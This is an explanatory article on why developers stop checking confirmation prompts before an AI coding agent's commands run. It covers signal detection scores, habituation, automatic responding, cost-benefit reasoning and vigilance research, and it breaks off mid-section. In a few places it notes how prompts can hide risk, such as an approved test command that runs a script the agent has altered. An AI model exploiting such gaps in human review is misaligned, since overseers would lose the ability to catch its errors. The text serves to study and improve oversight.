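# Habituation to Repeated Confirmation Prompts and Human Error Detection in Automated Systems

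## What is a confirmation prompt supposed to catch?

A confirmation prompt requires a person to approve or reject an action before a system carries it out. Desktop software has long shown such prompts before deleting files, and programs that let an AI model act on a computer now show them before running the model's commands. Designers hope that a person who has to answer will notice when something is wrong. Many also worry about habituation, a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that does not come from tired senses or muscles. By the hundredth identical prompt, the person may click without looking. Whether habituation matters and how to measure it depend on the kind of error the prompt is meant to catch.

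In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a language model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands. If a developer asks for a bug fix, for example, the model might change some code and then propose the command `npm test`. Claude Code, the program around the model, checks the command against the developer's permission rules in a fixed order. It starts with deny rules, which block the command, then checks ask rules, which force a prompt, and then allow rules, which let the command run without one. Anthropic also exempts a fixed set of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, but `npm test` is not among them. If no rule covers it and the session is in Manual mode, Claude Code shows a box with the description "Run the test suite", the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

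The developer then picks from four options. "Yes" runs the command. "No" stops the agent's turn, unless the developer types a comment, which the model receives as the reason before it continues working. Another option approves the command and saves a rule so that Claude Code stops asking about `npm test` in that project. The last approves the command and switches the session to auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the developer. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code. The prompt therefore mostly reaches developers who choose Manual mode, have written an ask rule, or work in an organisation that has turned auto mode off.

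### Slips and system errors

The developer can do all of this in under a second. Whether that is enough time depends on whose error the prompt is meant to stop.

The older sort of confirmation prompt guards against slips, which the psychologist Donald Norman defined in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983) as cases where the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. Microsoft's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* describes a user who aims for "Explore" in a menu, slides the mouse one item too far to "Empty Recycle Bin", and loses the files. A prompt can catch this because the user knows whether they meant to empty the bin, and a short pause gives them the chance to notice that they didn't.

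Microsoft's *Confirmations*, a design guideline written for Windows 7, defines a confirmation in part as a prompt that results directly from an action the user started. The guideline notes that the user therefore nearly always wants to proceed, and that the exceptions are accidental clicks and consequences the user did not foresee.

A pause helps much less when people intended an action but were wrong to take it. Calvin University makes the usual distinction between slips, which are unintended actions, and mistakes, which come from deliberately applying the wrong rule or knowledge. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii sent the public a false missile alert. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) classes this as a mistake from the worker's own perspective. He intended to send the alert, so a prompt asking whether he was sure had no slip to catch. The US Federal Communications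 Commission criticised the software because drills and real alerts shared the same confirmation sequence, and because a single employee could both issue and confirm a real alert, without a second person who might have questioned whether there was a missile.

The developer looking at `npm test` is in that second person's position. They did not choose the command, so they cannot answer the prompt by recalling what they meant to do. They have to judge whether the command does what the description claims, whether it fits the task, and what else it might do. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". If the model edited that file a minute ago, the same command could start something quite different, and the prompt would not show the change. To catch an error by the system, the developer therefore has to read the command, compare it with the request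 and sometimes open another file. A forced five-second delay might help someone whose finger slipped, but it would not help someone who cannot read a shell command.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. In their framework, error detection works only if the errors are detectable, the overseer is capable of identifying them, and the available interventions are effective. The framework came out of a research seminar and is not an experimental result, but it separates problems that the phrase "human in the loop" treats as one. Even without repetition, a prompt can fail because it leaves out the evidence or because the person lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Microsoft shows an old Internet Explorer security prompt that advised against displaying a page but didn't properly explain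 the risk, so a user could make the wrong choice the first time they saw it.

### Uniform and selective friction

Any confirmation prompt adds friction. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a friction as a deliberate design element that increases the time, effort or mental load of accessing an AI's output, in order to make the person think about the task. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. The same idea applies to a confirmation prompt, where the friction comes before an action instead of an answer.

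Uniform friction adds the same extra step to every action, however likely the action is to be wrong, while selective friction adds it only to actions that some signal marks as risky or uncertain. In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, people first took a quiz with five questions on each of four topics. They then answered multiple-choice questions and could press a button to see a language model's prediction. On topics where the person had outscored the model, a second button appeared, which compared the two scores and asked whether the person still wanted to see the prediction. On the other topics, one click was enough. The signal in this experiment was the person's expertise, but other systems could use the model's stated uncertainty or the damage an action might do.

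Products tend to mix selective and uniform friction. Manual mode in Claude Code lets read-only commands through and asks about most others, so it selects by type of command, not by how likely a particular command is to be wrong. Among the commands that trigger a prompt, a harmless test run and a disastrous deletion get much the same one. Testing whether selective friction keeps people checking requires a way to measure their checking.

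### Scoring the answers

Signal detection theory provides scores for how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. Psychologists first used it to study perception. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour on a CT scan. The tumour is either present or absent, and the radiologist either reports one or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. For a confirmation prompt, a wrong action corresponds to the tumour, and rejecting the action corresponds to reporting it.

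| | Person rejects | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong action** | Hit | Miss |
| **Correct action** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The label in the last cell is confusing. In a "correct rejection", the person rejects the idea that anything is wrong, so here the term means approving a correct action.

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong actions that the person rejects. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct actions that the person rejects. A high hit rate doesn't prove skill, since anyone can score 100% by rejecting everything. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to measure skill separately from the tendency to reject. The person forms an impression of how wrong each action looks, and rejects it if the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Wrong actions look worse on average, but the two groups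 overlap because some correct commands look alarming and some harmful ones look routine. Both rates therefore depend on sensitivity, which is how far apart the two groups are in the person's mind, and on where the person sets the criterion. In a jury trial, for example, instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent.

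Two formulas pull these apart:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, and z is positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. A d' of 0 means that the person cannot tell wrong actions from correct ones, and larger values mean that they tell them apart better. A c of 0 means that the person leans neither way, and a positive c means that they lean towards approval. Some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so comparing studies requires checking which formula each one uses.

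Suppose a person reviews 200 actions, of which 10 are wrong. They reject 8 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 190 correct ones. H is 8/10, or 0.80, and F is 19/190, or 0.10. On the bell curve, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. d' is therefore 0.84 + 1.28, about 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2, about 0.22. This person is fairly good at spotting errors and leans slightly towards approving.

This separation depends on the theory's assumptions that impressions of wrong and correct actions both follow bell curves and that the two curves have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. If it fails, d' can change when only the person's threshold has moved. Researchers cannot test either assumption with yes-or-no answers, which are the kind a confirmation prompt collects. They need graded answers, such as people's ratings of how sure they are that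 each action is wrong.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

The person in the example approves 173 of 200 actions, or 86.5%. A high or rising approval rate does not show that people have stopped checking, though it is easy to use it that way because logs record it automatically.

A high approval rate for a coding agent, Claude Code included, is consistent with both perfect review and no review at all. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong. A perfect reviewer and one who rejects 3% of prompts at random without reading them would both approve about 97% of the actions, but the perfect reviewer would stop all 30 wrong ones, while the random reviewer would stop about one.

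The algebra shows why. If p is the share of actions that are wrong, then

approval rate = 1 − [pH + (1 − p)F]

This equation has two unknowns, H and F, and outside a laboratory p is usually unknown too. Reviewers with many different values of H and F can therefore produce the same number.

Watching the rate over time does not solve the problem. Suppose the person from the example comes back a month later, reviews another 200 actions with 10 wrong ones among them, and now approves 188, or 94%. At least three stories fit:

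| | Wrong actions rejected (of 10) | Correct actions rejected (of 190) | Approval rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 19 | 86.5% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later: better at telling them apart | 8 | 4 | 94% | 2.87 | 0.60 |
| Later: only readier to approve | 6 | 6 | 94% | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| Later: worse at telling them apart | 3 | 9 | 94% | 1.15 | 1.10 |

In the first of the later rows, the person has learned which odd-looking commands are harmless and still catches as many errors as before. In the last row, they miss seven errors out of ten. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell whether the person had improved or got worse. The two cases also need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov note that quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their bias has changed rather than their sensitivity. The remedies that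 followed from that finding would fail if sensitivity had declined instead.

The approval rate can also rise without any change in the person. If H stays at 0.80 and F at 0.10, but the share of wrong actions falls from 5% to 1% because the agent has improved, the approval rate rises from 86.5% to 89.3%.

Microsoft's old guideline comes close to making this mistake by advising designers to remove a confirmation if users are likely to give the same answer, say, 98% of the time. That is sensible enough for slips, since a prompt that almost everyone answers "Yes" mostly annoys people who meant what they did. But if designers applied the same rule to an agent's proposals, they could remove a prompt that users rejected only 2% of the time, even if those rejections had stopped the agent from wiping a disk. Microsoft does allow for possible exceptions for security, legal or safety issues, and an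 agent with access to a developer's files would often qualify.

Calculating H requires knowing which actions were wrong, and an approval log does not contain that information. Researchers therefore plant seeded errors, which are wrong actions whose place in the sequence they know. They need to plant a fair number. With only 10, as in the example, one extra miss lowers the hit rate from 0.80 to 0.70 and d' from 2.12 to 1.81. A reviewer who catches all 10 and rejects no correct actions gets an infinite d', because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. One common correction is to add 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of wrong actions and the number of correct ones, before calculating the rates. This gives the perfect reviewer a d' of about 4.5, which depends partly on how many errors the researchers planted.

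## Why would a prompt that appears every time stop working?

Seeded errors can show that a reviewer catches fewer wrong actions than they did a month ago, but not why. At least four processes could be responsible. The reviewer may have habituated to the prompt, so that they no longer notice it. They may have answered "Yes" so often that they now do it without deciding. They may have concluded, perhaps correctly, that checking isn't worth the time. Or they may just be tired. All of this is commonly called alert fatigue, a poor name because fatigue is only one of the possible causes. A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A night's sleep helps a tired reviewer, but it doesn't give someone who has decided that checking isn't worth the time a new reason to check.

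### Habituation

A cat that hears a bell turns its head towards the sound. If the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn to the bell as it did at first. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, use this example to explain why tired senses or muscles cannot account for habituation. The first relay in the cat's hearing system still responds to the bell as strongly as before, and its neck muscles still work, so the change must occur somewhere between them.

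Looking at a confirmation prompt and reading the command is the equivalent of turning the head. A fully habituated developer stops doing this but still answers every prompt, because the program waits until someone does. The log therefore doesn't show that they stopped looking.

In a 1966 review, Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation that researchers had found across many species. Rankin and colleagues revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some effects last for hours, days or weeks. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues quote the revised list in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation* (2019). Most of the features apply to prompts in obvious ways.

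Other things being equal, the more often a stimulus appears, the faster and further the response to it falls. If the stimulus stops for a while, the response recovers at least partly, but after several rounds of repetition and rest, each new decline is faster or deeper. A developer who clicked through forty prompts on Friday might read the first ten properly on Monday, but only the first two a few Mondays later. Repetition also has an effect after the response has stopped falling. Someone who already ignores the prompt and then sees it another 300 times may take longer to recover than someone who gets a break as soon as they start ignoring it.

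People and animals also habituate faster to weak stimuli, and their response to a very strong stimulus may not noticeably decline. This suggests a large red box with a sound would hold attention longer than a small grey one.

Both of these effects can reverse, though, depending on when researchers measure them. Davis and Egger describe startle experiments in which rats heard sounds at either short or long intervals. During the repetitions, the response fell faster with short intervals. But when the researchers then tested all the rats at the same interval, those that had heard the sounds at long intervals showed the greater decrease. Similarly, loud sounds kept the response high during the repetitions but left a larger decrease when all the rats later heard the same sound. A rat's startle response is very different from a developer's response to a shell command, but these results are a reason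 not to assume that rarer or louder prompts cause less lasting habituation just because people respond to them better at the time.

The short-term and long-term declines may have different causes. In a model by the psychologist Allan Wagner, the mind represents a stimulus as a large set of elements. Each element is inactive, active or refractory, which means it cannot become active again yet. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated a stimulus that activated 80% of the inactive elements. In each time step after that, 10% of the active elements became refractory and 2% of the refractory ones became inactive again. Because elements left the active state much faster than they became available again, an identical stimulus 32 steps later produced only about half as much activity as the first.

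That decline disappears with time, but a lasting one comes from the surroundings. After enough repetitions in one place, the animal comes to expect the stimulus there, which puts some of the elements into the refractory state before the stimulus arrives. The simulations were not fitted to any particular experiment, so they show that one mechanism could produce all ten features, but not that it does so in people.

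*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be specific to the context in which it took place. If that holds for prompts, a developer who no longer notices the box in their everyday project might notice it again on an unfamiliar machine.

#### Similar prompts and sudden shocks

Thompson and Spencer's list included generalisation, the spread of habituation to other stimuli. Rankin and colleagues emphasised that this spread has limits, so the response to a new stimulus may stay strong even when the response to the old one has fallen. Both can be true, since the spread depends on how similar the stimuli are.

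Habituation is a serious problem for prompts that share a template. In Claude Code, the prompts for a test run and for a deletion differ mainly in the command and its description. The psychologist E. N. Sokolov proposed in 1960 that the brain builds a model of a repeated stimulus and suppresses the response to anything that matches it. If a developer's model of the prompt includes the template but not the command, a deletion prompt will match it as well as a test-run prompt does, and habituation to hundreds of harmless prompts will carry over to the dangerous one.

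Dishabituation is the return of a habituated response after a different, usually strong, stimulus. It is easy to confuse with the effect of a redesign. A developer who looks harder at a prompt because it has turned orange is responding to a new stimulus, which shows only that their habituation was specific to the grey prompt. Dishabituation would mean looking harder at the same grey prompt because the agent had just crashed the build. The effect also weakens with repetition, so the fifth crash should restore less attention than the first.

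Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, explained dishabituation with a dual-process theory. A repeated stimulus sets off one process that weakens the response (habituation) and another that strengthens it (sensitisation). The two processes develop independently and combine to produce the observed behaviour. They supported the theory with experiments on the leg reflex of cats with severed spinal cords and the startle response of intact rats.

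In this theory the crash adds sensitisation but leaves the developer's habituation in place. Since sensitisation may fade sooner, the developer can soon be ignoring the prompt again without further repetition. The theory also allows attention to rise before it falls, for example if the first few prompts are alarming. Steady attention could then hide two changes that cancel out.

### Automatic responding

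A reviewer can also look at a prompt and still approve it without deciding anything. For this reason, *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which used brain imaging and eye tracking to study habituation, distinguishes habituation from habit. Habituation reduces attention to the warning. A habit is a learned behaviour that a cue sets off, such as clicking "Yes" when the box appears.

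*Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977) reports the classic experiments on how practice makes a response automatic. In one of them, four people searched for letters. Before each trial, they saw four consonants to look for. They then watched 20 displays in quick succession, each showing two characters for a fifth of a second, and responded if they spotted one of the four consonants. Each person's targets always came from one half of the alphabet, and the remaining letters came from the other half. Shiffrin and Schneider call this a consistent mapping because a given letter always requires the same response. In a varied mapping, a letter might be a target on one trial and irrelevant on the next.

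With a consistent mapping, people's hit rate rose from 56% in the first 60 trials to about 90% after 1,500, and their false-alarm rate fell from 13% to about 3%, so their sensitivity (d') rose from roughly 1.3 to 3.2. They also reported that after about 600 trials they gradually stopped rehearsing the letters and were no longer aware of any effort.

After 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the two halves of the alphabet and told the participants so. Their earlier practice still interfered, and their hit rate fell well below where it had been when they were beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90% after the swap, compared with about 900 originally.

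A prompt that always gets the answer "Yes" is also a consistent mapping, since the same box always requires the same click. This is an inference from letters to prompts. The mapping also isn't perfect, because real agents sometimes propose wrong actions. But if "Yes" is the right answer to 97 out of 100 prompts, a person gets far more practice at approving than at anything else.

The experiment also suggests that automatic responding isn't bad in itself, because practice made people better at detecting targets. If every dangerous command contained the same visible sign, a reviewer might learn to spot it without effort. But the most consistent feature of an ordinary confirmation prompt is the box itself, which reviewers learn to associate with answering "Yes".

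#### Remembering the answer

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explains automatic performance as a kind of memory. Logan's example is a child learning to add. At first the child works out 4 + 3 by counting, which is slow but gives the right answer. Each time, the child stores the problem with its answer. After enough practice, the child remembers the answer instead of counting.

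The theory assumes that paying attention to something is enough to store it in memory, that paying attention to it is also enough to retrieve whatever went with it before, and that people store each encounter separately instead of merging them into one general impression. As stored encounters pile up, memory becomes the faster way to reach an answer, and the person eventually relies on it every time.

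For a prompt, the slow method is to read the command and judge whether it is safe. After a few hundred approvals, the developer may remember "Yes" before they finish reading. In that case, they are recalling their earlier answers rather than judging this command.

Logan's theory also accounts for how fast people speed up with practice. The time to do a task usually falls along a power function:

T = A + B × N^(−r)

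Here T is the time the task takes, N is the number of practice trials, A is the fastest time the person can ever reach, B is how much they can improve, and r is how quickly they learn. If A is 0.5 seconds, B is 10 seconds and r is 0.5, the first prompt takes 10.5 seconds, the 25th 2.5, the 100th 1.5 and the 400th 1.0, so most of the change comes early. A curve like this also appears when people really do get better at a task, so a reviewer's falling response times don't prove that they have stopped checking.

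What the developer pays attention to makes a large difference. Logan argues that automatic performance is specific to the stimuli in training and transfers poorly to new ones. A developer who reads the commands learns to answer "Yes" to `npm test`, but has no stored answer for a command they have never seen. If they attend only to the box, they learn to answer "Yes" whenever it appears, whatever the command. In either case, the developer can still go back to reading if something makes them want to, just as adults can still add by counting.

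### Rational economising

Sometimes it is sensible not to read the prompt, because checking takes time and most actions are fine. Explanations based on habituation and automatic responding both make not reading it sound like a failure.

*Habituation as optimal filtering* makes a similar point about much simpler organisms. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when something touches it, which protects them but reduces photosynthesis. A plant that stayed closed through every rain shower would lose a lot of photosynthesis. It therefore makes sense to close only for real threats, but a touch alone doesn't show whether there is one. The plant doesn't need to calculate this tradeoff, though a human reviewer might, at least roughly.

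An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits gives the rule. Checking an action is worthwhile only if

p × h × L > C

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, h is the chance that checking catches the error, L is the loss that catching it prevents, and C is the cost of checking. (The capital C keeps this cost apart from the criterion, c.) The left side is what a check saves on average and the right side is what it costs.

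Suppose that a proper check takes 20 seconds, that a wrong action costs half an hour to repair, or 1,800 seconds, and that a check catches 80% of errors. Dividing C by h × L gives the point where checking breaks even:

20 / (0.8 × 1,800) = 20 / 1,440 ≈ 0.0139

So checking saves time overall only if more than about 1.4% of actions, or one in 72, are wrong. Each check takes 20 seconds. If the agent gets 3% of actions wrong, a check saves 43 seconds on average. If it gets 1% wrong, a check saves only about 14 seconds, and a developer who approves everything unread loses less time.

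The result depends heavily on the other numbers. If a wrong action destroys a full eight-hour day of work, the break-even point falls to about 0.09%, and checking is worthwhile even with a very reliable agent. If the developer can hardly read shell commands and h is only 0.05, the break-even point rises to about 22%, so checking is rarely worthwhile despite the half-hour loss. The developer can also glance at the command instead of checking it fully. A two-second glance that catches 30% of errors has a break-even point of about 0.4%, so with an agent that gets 1% wrong, a glance would be worthwhile but a full check wouldn't.

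The rule is easy to misuse, since L depends on whose losses are counted. If a wrong command leaks customers' data, the developer may lose an afternoon, while the customers may lose much more. A developer who counts only their own time could skip a check that everyone else would want them to make. Averages also obscure rare disasters, and a reviewer who has never experienced one may leave it out of L altogether.

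#### How learning about the agent can look like habituation

People seldom know p in advance. They have to estimate it from experience, and this alone can make checking decline.

A developer who starts with no idea how reliable an agent is could estimate the chance that its next action is wrong with the rule of succession, which divides the number of wrong actions so far plus 1 by the total number of actions plus 2. This example assumes that wrong actions eventually come to light, even if the developer didn't check them. With the 20-second check and the half-hour loss, the developer checks as long as the estimate stays above 1 in 72. If no errors turn up, they check the first 70 actions and approve the 71st without reading it.

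The developer checks less after repeated identical prompts because they have learned something about the agent. From the outside this looks a lot like habituation, but they are just as alert as on the first day.

If the 71st action is wrong, the estimate rises to 2 in 73, or about 2.7%, and the developer starts checking again. They keep checking for another 71 actions if those are all correct. Dishabituation would also make the developer resume checking after an error, but this effect should fade as the shock wears off.

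The assumption that errors come to light matters because damage from a wrong action can go unnoticed for months. During that time, a developer who has stopped checking gets no evidence that would make them start again, and their estimate of the agent's error rate keeps falling even if the agent is getting worse.

### Fatigue

A reviewer may miss errors because of tiredness rather than habituation. Researchers who study habituation have to rule out tiredness first, usually with one of two tests listed in the Encyclopedia of Psychopharmacology's *Habituation*. They check whether a strong, different stimulus brings the old response back (dishabituation) or whether the response still occurs to other stimuli (stimulus specificity). If either happens, the muscles and senses must have been working.

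*Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* describes experiments on fruit flies, which jump when they smell an odor but jump less as it repeats. After the researchers shook the flies hard, they jumped at the odor more than they did after rest alone, an effect called dishabituation. Shaking could not have restored strength to tired flies, so fatigue does not explain why they had been jumping less.

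This test is weaker for people at a desk, because their fatigue is mostly mental. News that the agent has just deleted a folder might wake up a tired developer for a few minutes, just as it might dishabituate a rested one. Stimulus specificity seems more useful here. A tired developer should do worse at anything that takes concentration, such as reviewing a colleague's code, while a habituated one should do worse only with the prompt and things that resemble it.

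Fatigue should also follow hours of effort more closely than the number of identical prompts. Someone who has clicked through 200 prompts by mid-morning may be less tired than someone who has seen only five by the end of a ten-hour shift. Frequent prompts can add to fatigue, especially for a person who reads each one, so the most conscientious reviewer should tire fastest.

### Why uniform friction is the worst case

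Under uniform friction, the prompt appears often, looks the same each time and gives no information about errors. Each of these properties worsens at least one of the first three processes.

People probably habituate to a repeated prompt mainly because it is always the same, which gives them nothing new to respond to. When harmless and dangerous prompts share a template, habituation to the harmless ones spreads more easily to the dangerous ones. Responses decline faster within a session when prompts are more frequent, but the experiments on startle make the effect of frequency over weeks harder to predict.

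People learn to answer a prompt automatically only when it consistently calls for the same response. If an agent proposes mostly correct actions and every action triggers a prompt, the right answer is nearly always "Yes". People would be much less likely to learn a single answer if they had good reason to reject half the prompts.

The effect on rational economising is the easiest to quantify. Suppose an agent asks for confirmation before each of 1,000 actions, 10 of which are wrong. With the same 20-second check and half-hour loss, the 1% chance that a given action is wrong is below the break-even point. A developer who follows the rule therefore skips every check and misses all 10 errors.

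Now suppose a signal marks 100 of the actions as risky, including 7 of the 10 wrong ones. If only those 100 trigger a prompt, each prompted action has a 7% chance of being wrong. A check takes 20 seconds but saves about 101 seconds on average, so the developer checks all 100 and catches between five and six errors. The other three errors go through without a prompt, which is a real drawback, but a developer who saw a prompt every time would have approved those three as well.

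Those numbers assume a good signal. If the system marked 100 actions at random, each would still have a 1% chance of being wrong, so the prompts would be rarer but no more worth reading. To change the economiser's decision, the prompts have to go to actions that are more likely to be wrong, or that would do more damage if they were.

Fatigue fits the pattern less well because it depends on total effort. A thousand varied prompts that demand careful reading could tire someone more than a thousand identical ones they ignore.

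### What would tell the processes apart

Since all four processes can lead to the same missed error, researchers can distinguish them by changing something and seeing whether checking recovers. A rise in stakes, for instance, gives an economiser an immediate reason to check, but it shouldn't help someone who has habituated, because the prompt looks the same as before. A night's rest should help the person who has habituated but give the economiser little new reason to check.

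A visible error is less useful on its own for telling the four explanations apart, because it could increase checking under any of them. They differ in how long the increase lasts. Sensitisation fades, a tired person's attention soon drops again, and someone with a well-practised "Yes" has to keep making an effort to read. The economiser keeps checking until enough correct actions have lowered their estimate of the error rate again.

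The table lists what a researcher would expect to see under each process. "Checking" means how carefully the person examines the action, not how often they approve it. These expectations are deductions from theories based mostly on work on reflexes and letter search. Several of the processes may operate in one person at once.

| | After a rest | After a change of appearance | After a visible error | After a rise in stakes |
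|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Habituation** | Partial recovery, with a faster decline after each rest | More checking, unless the new prompt closely resembles the old one | A brief rise, smaller each time | No change if the prompt stays the same |
| **Automatic responding** | Little change | More checking if the change affects what the person attends to | More checking while the person makes an effort, with slips back to "Yes" | No change unless the person makes an effort to read |
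| **Rational economising** | No change | No change, unless the new look is a sign of likely error | More checking until enough correct actions follow | More checking at once |
| **Fatigue** | Recovery, in other tasks as well | Little change | A brief rise at most | Some extra effort that is hard to keep up |

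## Do people get worse at spotting errors, or only readier to approve?

A reviewer who misses more wrong actions than last month may have become worse at telling them from correct ones (lower sensitivity, or d') or only readier to approve (a higher c). People who complain that reviewers "stop paying attention" rarely say which they mean. Often they mean that the reviewer approves some prompts without looking, which both lowers d' and raises c.

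### What unread prompts do to the scores

Imagine a person who inspects a share of the prompts, *a*, and approves the rest unread. When they inspect, they reject wrong actions at a rate H and correct ones at a rate F. When they don't inspect, they reject nothing. Across all the prompts, then:

observed hit rate = *a*H + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *a*H

observed false-alarm rate = *a*F + (1 − *a*) × 0 = *a*F

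This is a mixture model because the log combines prompts the person read with prompts they didn't. The reviewer in the earlier example had an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.10. If they now inspect only one prompt in five, *a* is 0.2 and the observed rates are 0.16 and 0.02. z(0.16) is −0.99 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d' is −0.99 + 2.05, about 1.06, and c is −(−0.99 − 2.05)/2, about 1.52. Measured d' has halved, although the reviewer is as accurate as before on the prompts they inspect.

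| Share inspected | Observed hit rate | Observed false-alarm rate | Gap | Measured d' | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 70 points | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 35 points | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 14 points | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 7 points | 0.92 | 1.87 |

The gap between the two rejection rates is *a*(H − F), so it shrinks in proportion to *a*, the share of prompts the person reads. Finer distinctions shrink too. Take three commands that this person would reject 5%, 40% and 90% of the time after reading them. If *a* is 0.2, the rates fall to 1%, 8% and 18%, and a graph of rejection rate against how wrong a command looks has a shallower slope. Uniform friction can "flatten" sensitivity in the sense that whether an action is wrong makes less difference to the person's answer, though the person may not have lost any skill at reading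 commands.

This affects which remedy to choose. If a person reads only a fifth of the prompts, training that raises H from 0.80 to 0.95 would increase the share of wrong actions they catch from 16% to 19%. If they read half the prompts, they would catch 40% without any training.

#### Telling skipping from a stricter threshold

False alarms can help show which change has happened. Suppose one reviewer skips prompts, while another reads them all with a d' of 2.12 but has raised their threshold for rejecting, so that both catch only 16% of wrong actions. The one who reads everything would reject about one correct action in 1,100, and the one who skips prompts would reject one in 50. If 5% of actions are wrong, about 90% of the first group of rejections would be justified, compared with about 30% for the reviewer who skips prompts, the same as when that reviewer read everything.

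Seeing this difference takes many prompts. In 190 correct actions, the skipper would reject about four and the strict reader most likely none, and a few hasty clicks could hide that difference. A more direct method is to plant errors so blatant that anyone who reads the prompt will reject them. If a person rejects only 20% of those, *a* is about 0.2, and dividing the other observed rates by 0.2 gives H and F. But someone who catches 4 of 20 blatant errors could have a true rate from about 6% to 44%, so this method also needs many trials.

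The model assumes that a person is equally likely to inspect a wrong action and a correct one. Real reviewers may glance first and read only what looks odd. If a glance leads a reviewer to inspect half of the wrong actions and 15% of the correct ones, and H and F stay the same, the observed rates are 0.40 and 0.015 and d' is about 1.92. With 5% of actions wrong, this reviewer reads fewer prompts than the random skipper (about 17% instead of 20%) but catches 2.5 times as many errors.

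### Does sensitivity fall during a long watch?

Psychologists met the same ambiguity when they studied people who monitor a display for hours. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth took up the question of why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar. He found that detection declined as the watch went on, an effect researchers now call the vigilance decrement. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes one family of explanations, in which the task is demanding and gradually uses up a person's mental resources. A drop in detections alone doesn't show a loss of ability, though these explanations suggest one.

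*The vigilance decrement*, a review of the field's first 75 years, describes a proposal by the psychologist Michael Posner, following Donald Broadbent, that the effect depends on the pace of events. People lose sensitivity when events come quickly, he proposed, but keep it and only become more reluctant to report a signal when events come slowly. Posner speculated that rapid repetition makes the brain process anything resembling the repeated event less efficiently. If so, near-identical prompts in quick succession would reduce sensitivity the most. The evidence is indirect, though, because it compares detection rates from a visual task with brain responses to sounds.

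Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that apparent losses of sensitivity in vigilance tasks are often artefacts. Such an artefact can arise when false alarms are very rare. Suppose someone with a true sensitivity (d') of 4 reviews 10 wrong and 100 correct actions when fresh, and another such set an hour later. They catch 9 wrong actions the first time and 6 the second, purely because their threshold for rejecting an action has risen. They will most likely reject no correct actions in either session. The usual correction for zeros turns both false-alarm rates into about 0.5%, which hides the fall in the real rate. Measured d' therefore drops from 3.68 to 2.81, even though the person is still as good at telling wrong actions from correct ones.

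McCarley and Yamani proposed in 2021 that the vigilance decrement has three parts. People become less willing to report a signal, get worse at telling signals from other events, and have more lapses of attention. The lapses correspond to the unread prompts in the mixture model. On this account, a tired reviewer could be worse at spotting errors, readier to approve, and sometimes not looking at all. In September 2026, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek still listed why the decrement occurs among the field's central open questions in *Advances in vigilance research*.

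Vigilance experiments also differ from confirmation prompts in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in these experiments are brief, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A confirmation prompt also stays until the reviewer responds, so experiments on searching still images are the closer comparison.

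### Why people miss rare targets

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, and researchers vary how often a target is present. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, used images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. If confirmation prompts work the same way, people will approve a larger share of a more reliable agent's errors.

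Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that people had seen many of the rare targets they missed and had just answered too fast. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothing, birds, and fruit and vegetables. Each person did 1,400 searches and knew in advance roughly how often a tool would appear. Half of them could press a key during the next search to reverse their previous answer. Neither group got feedback on whether their answers were right.

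| Searches with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before using the correction key | Missed after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

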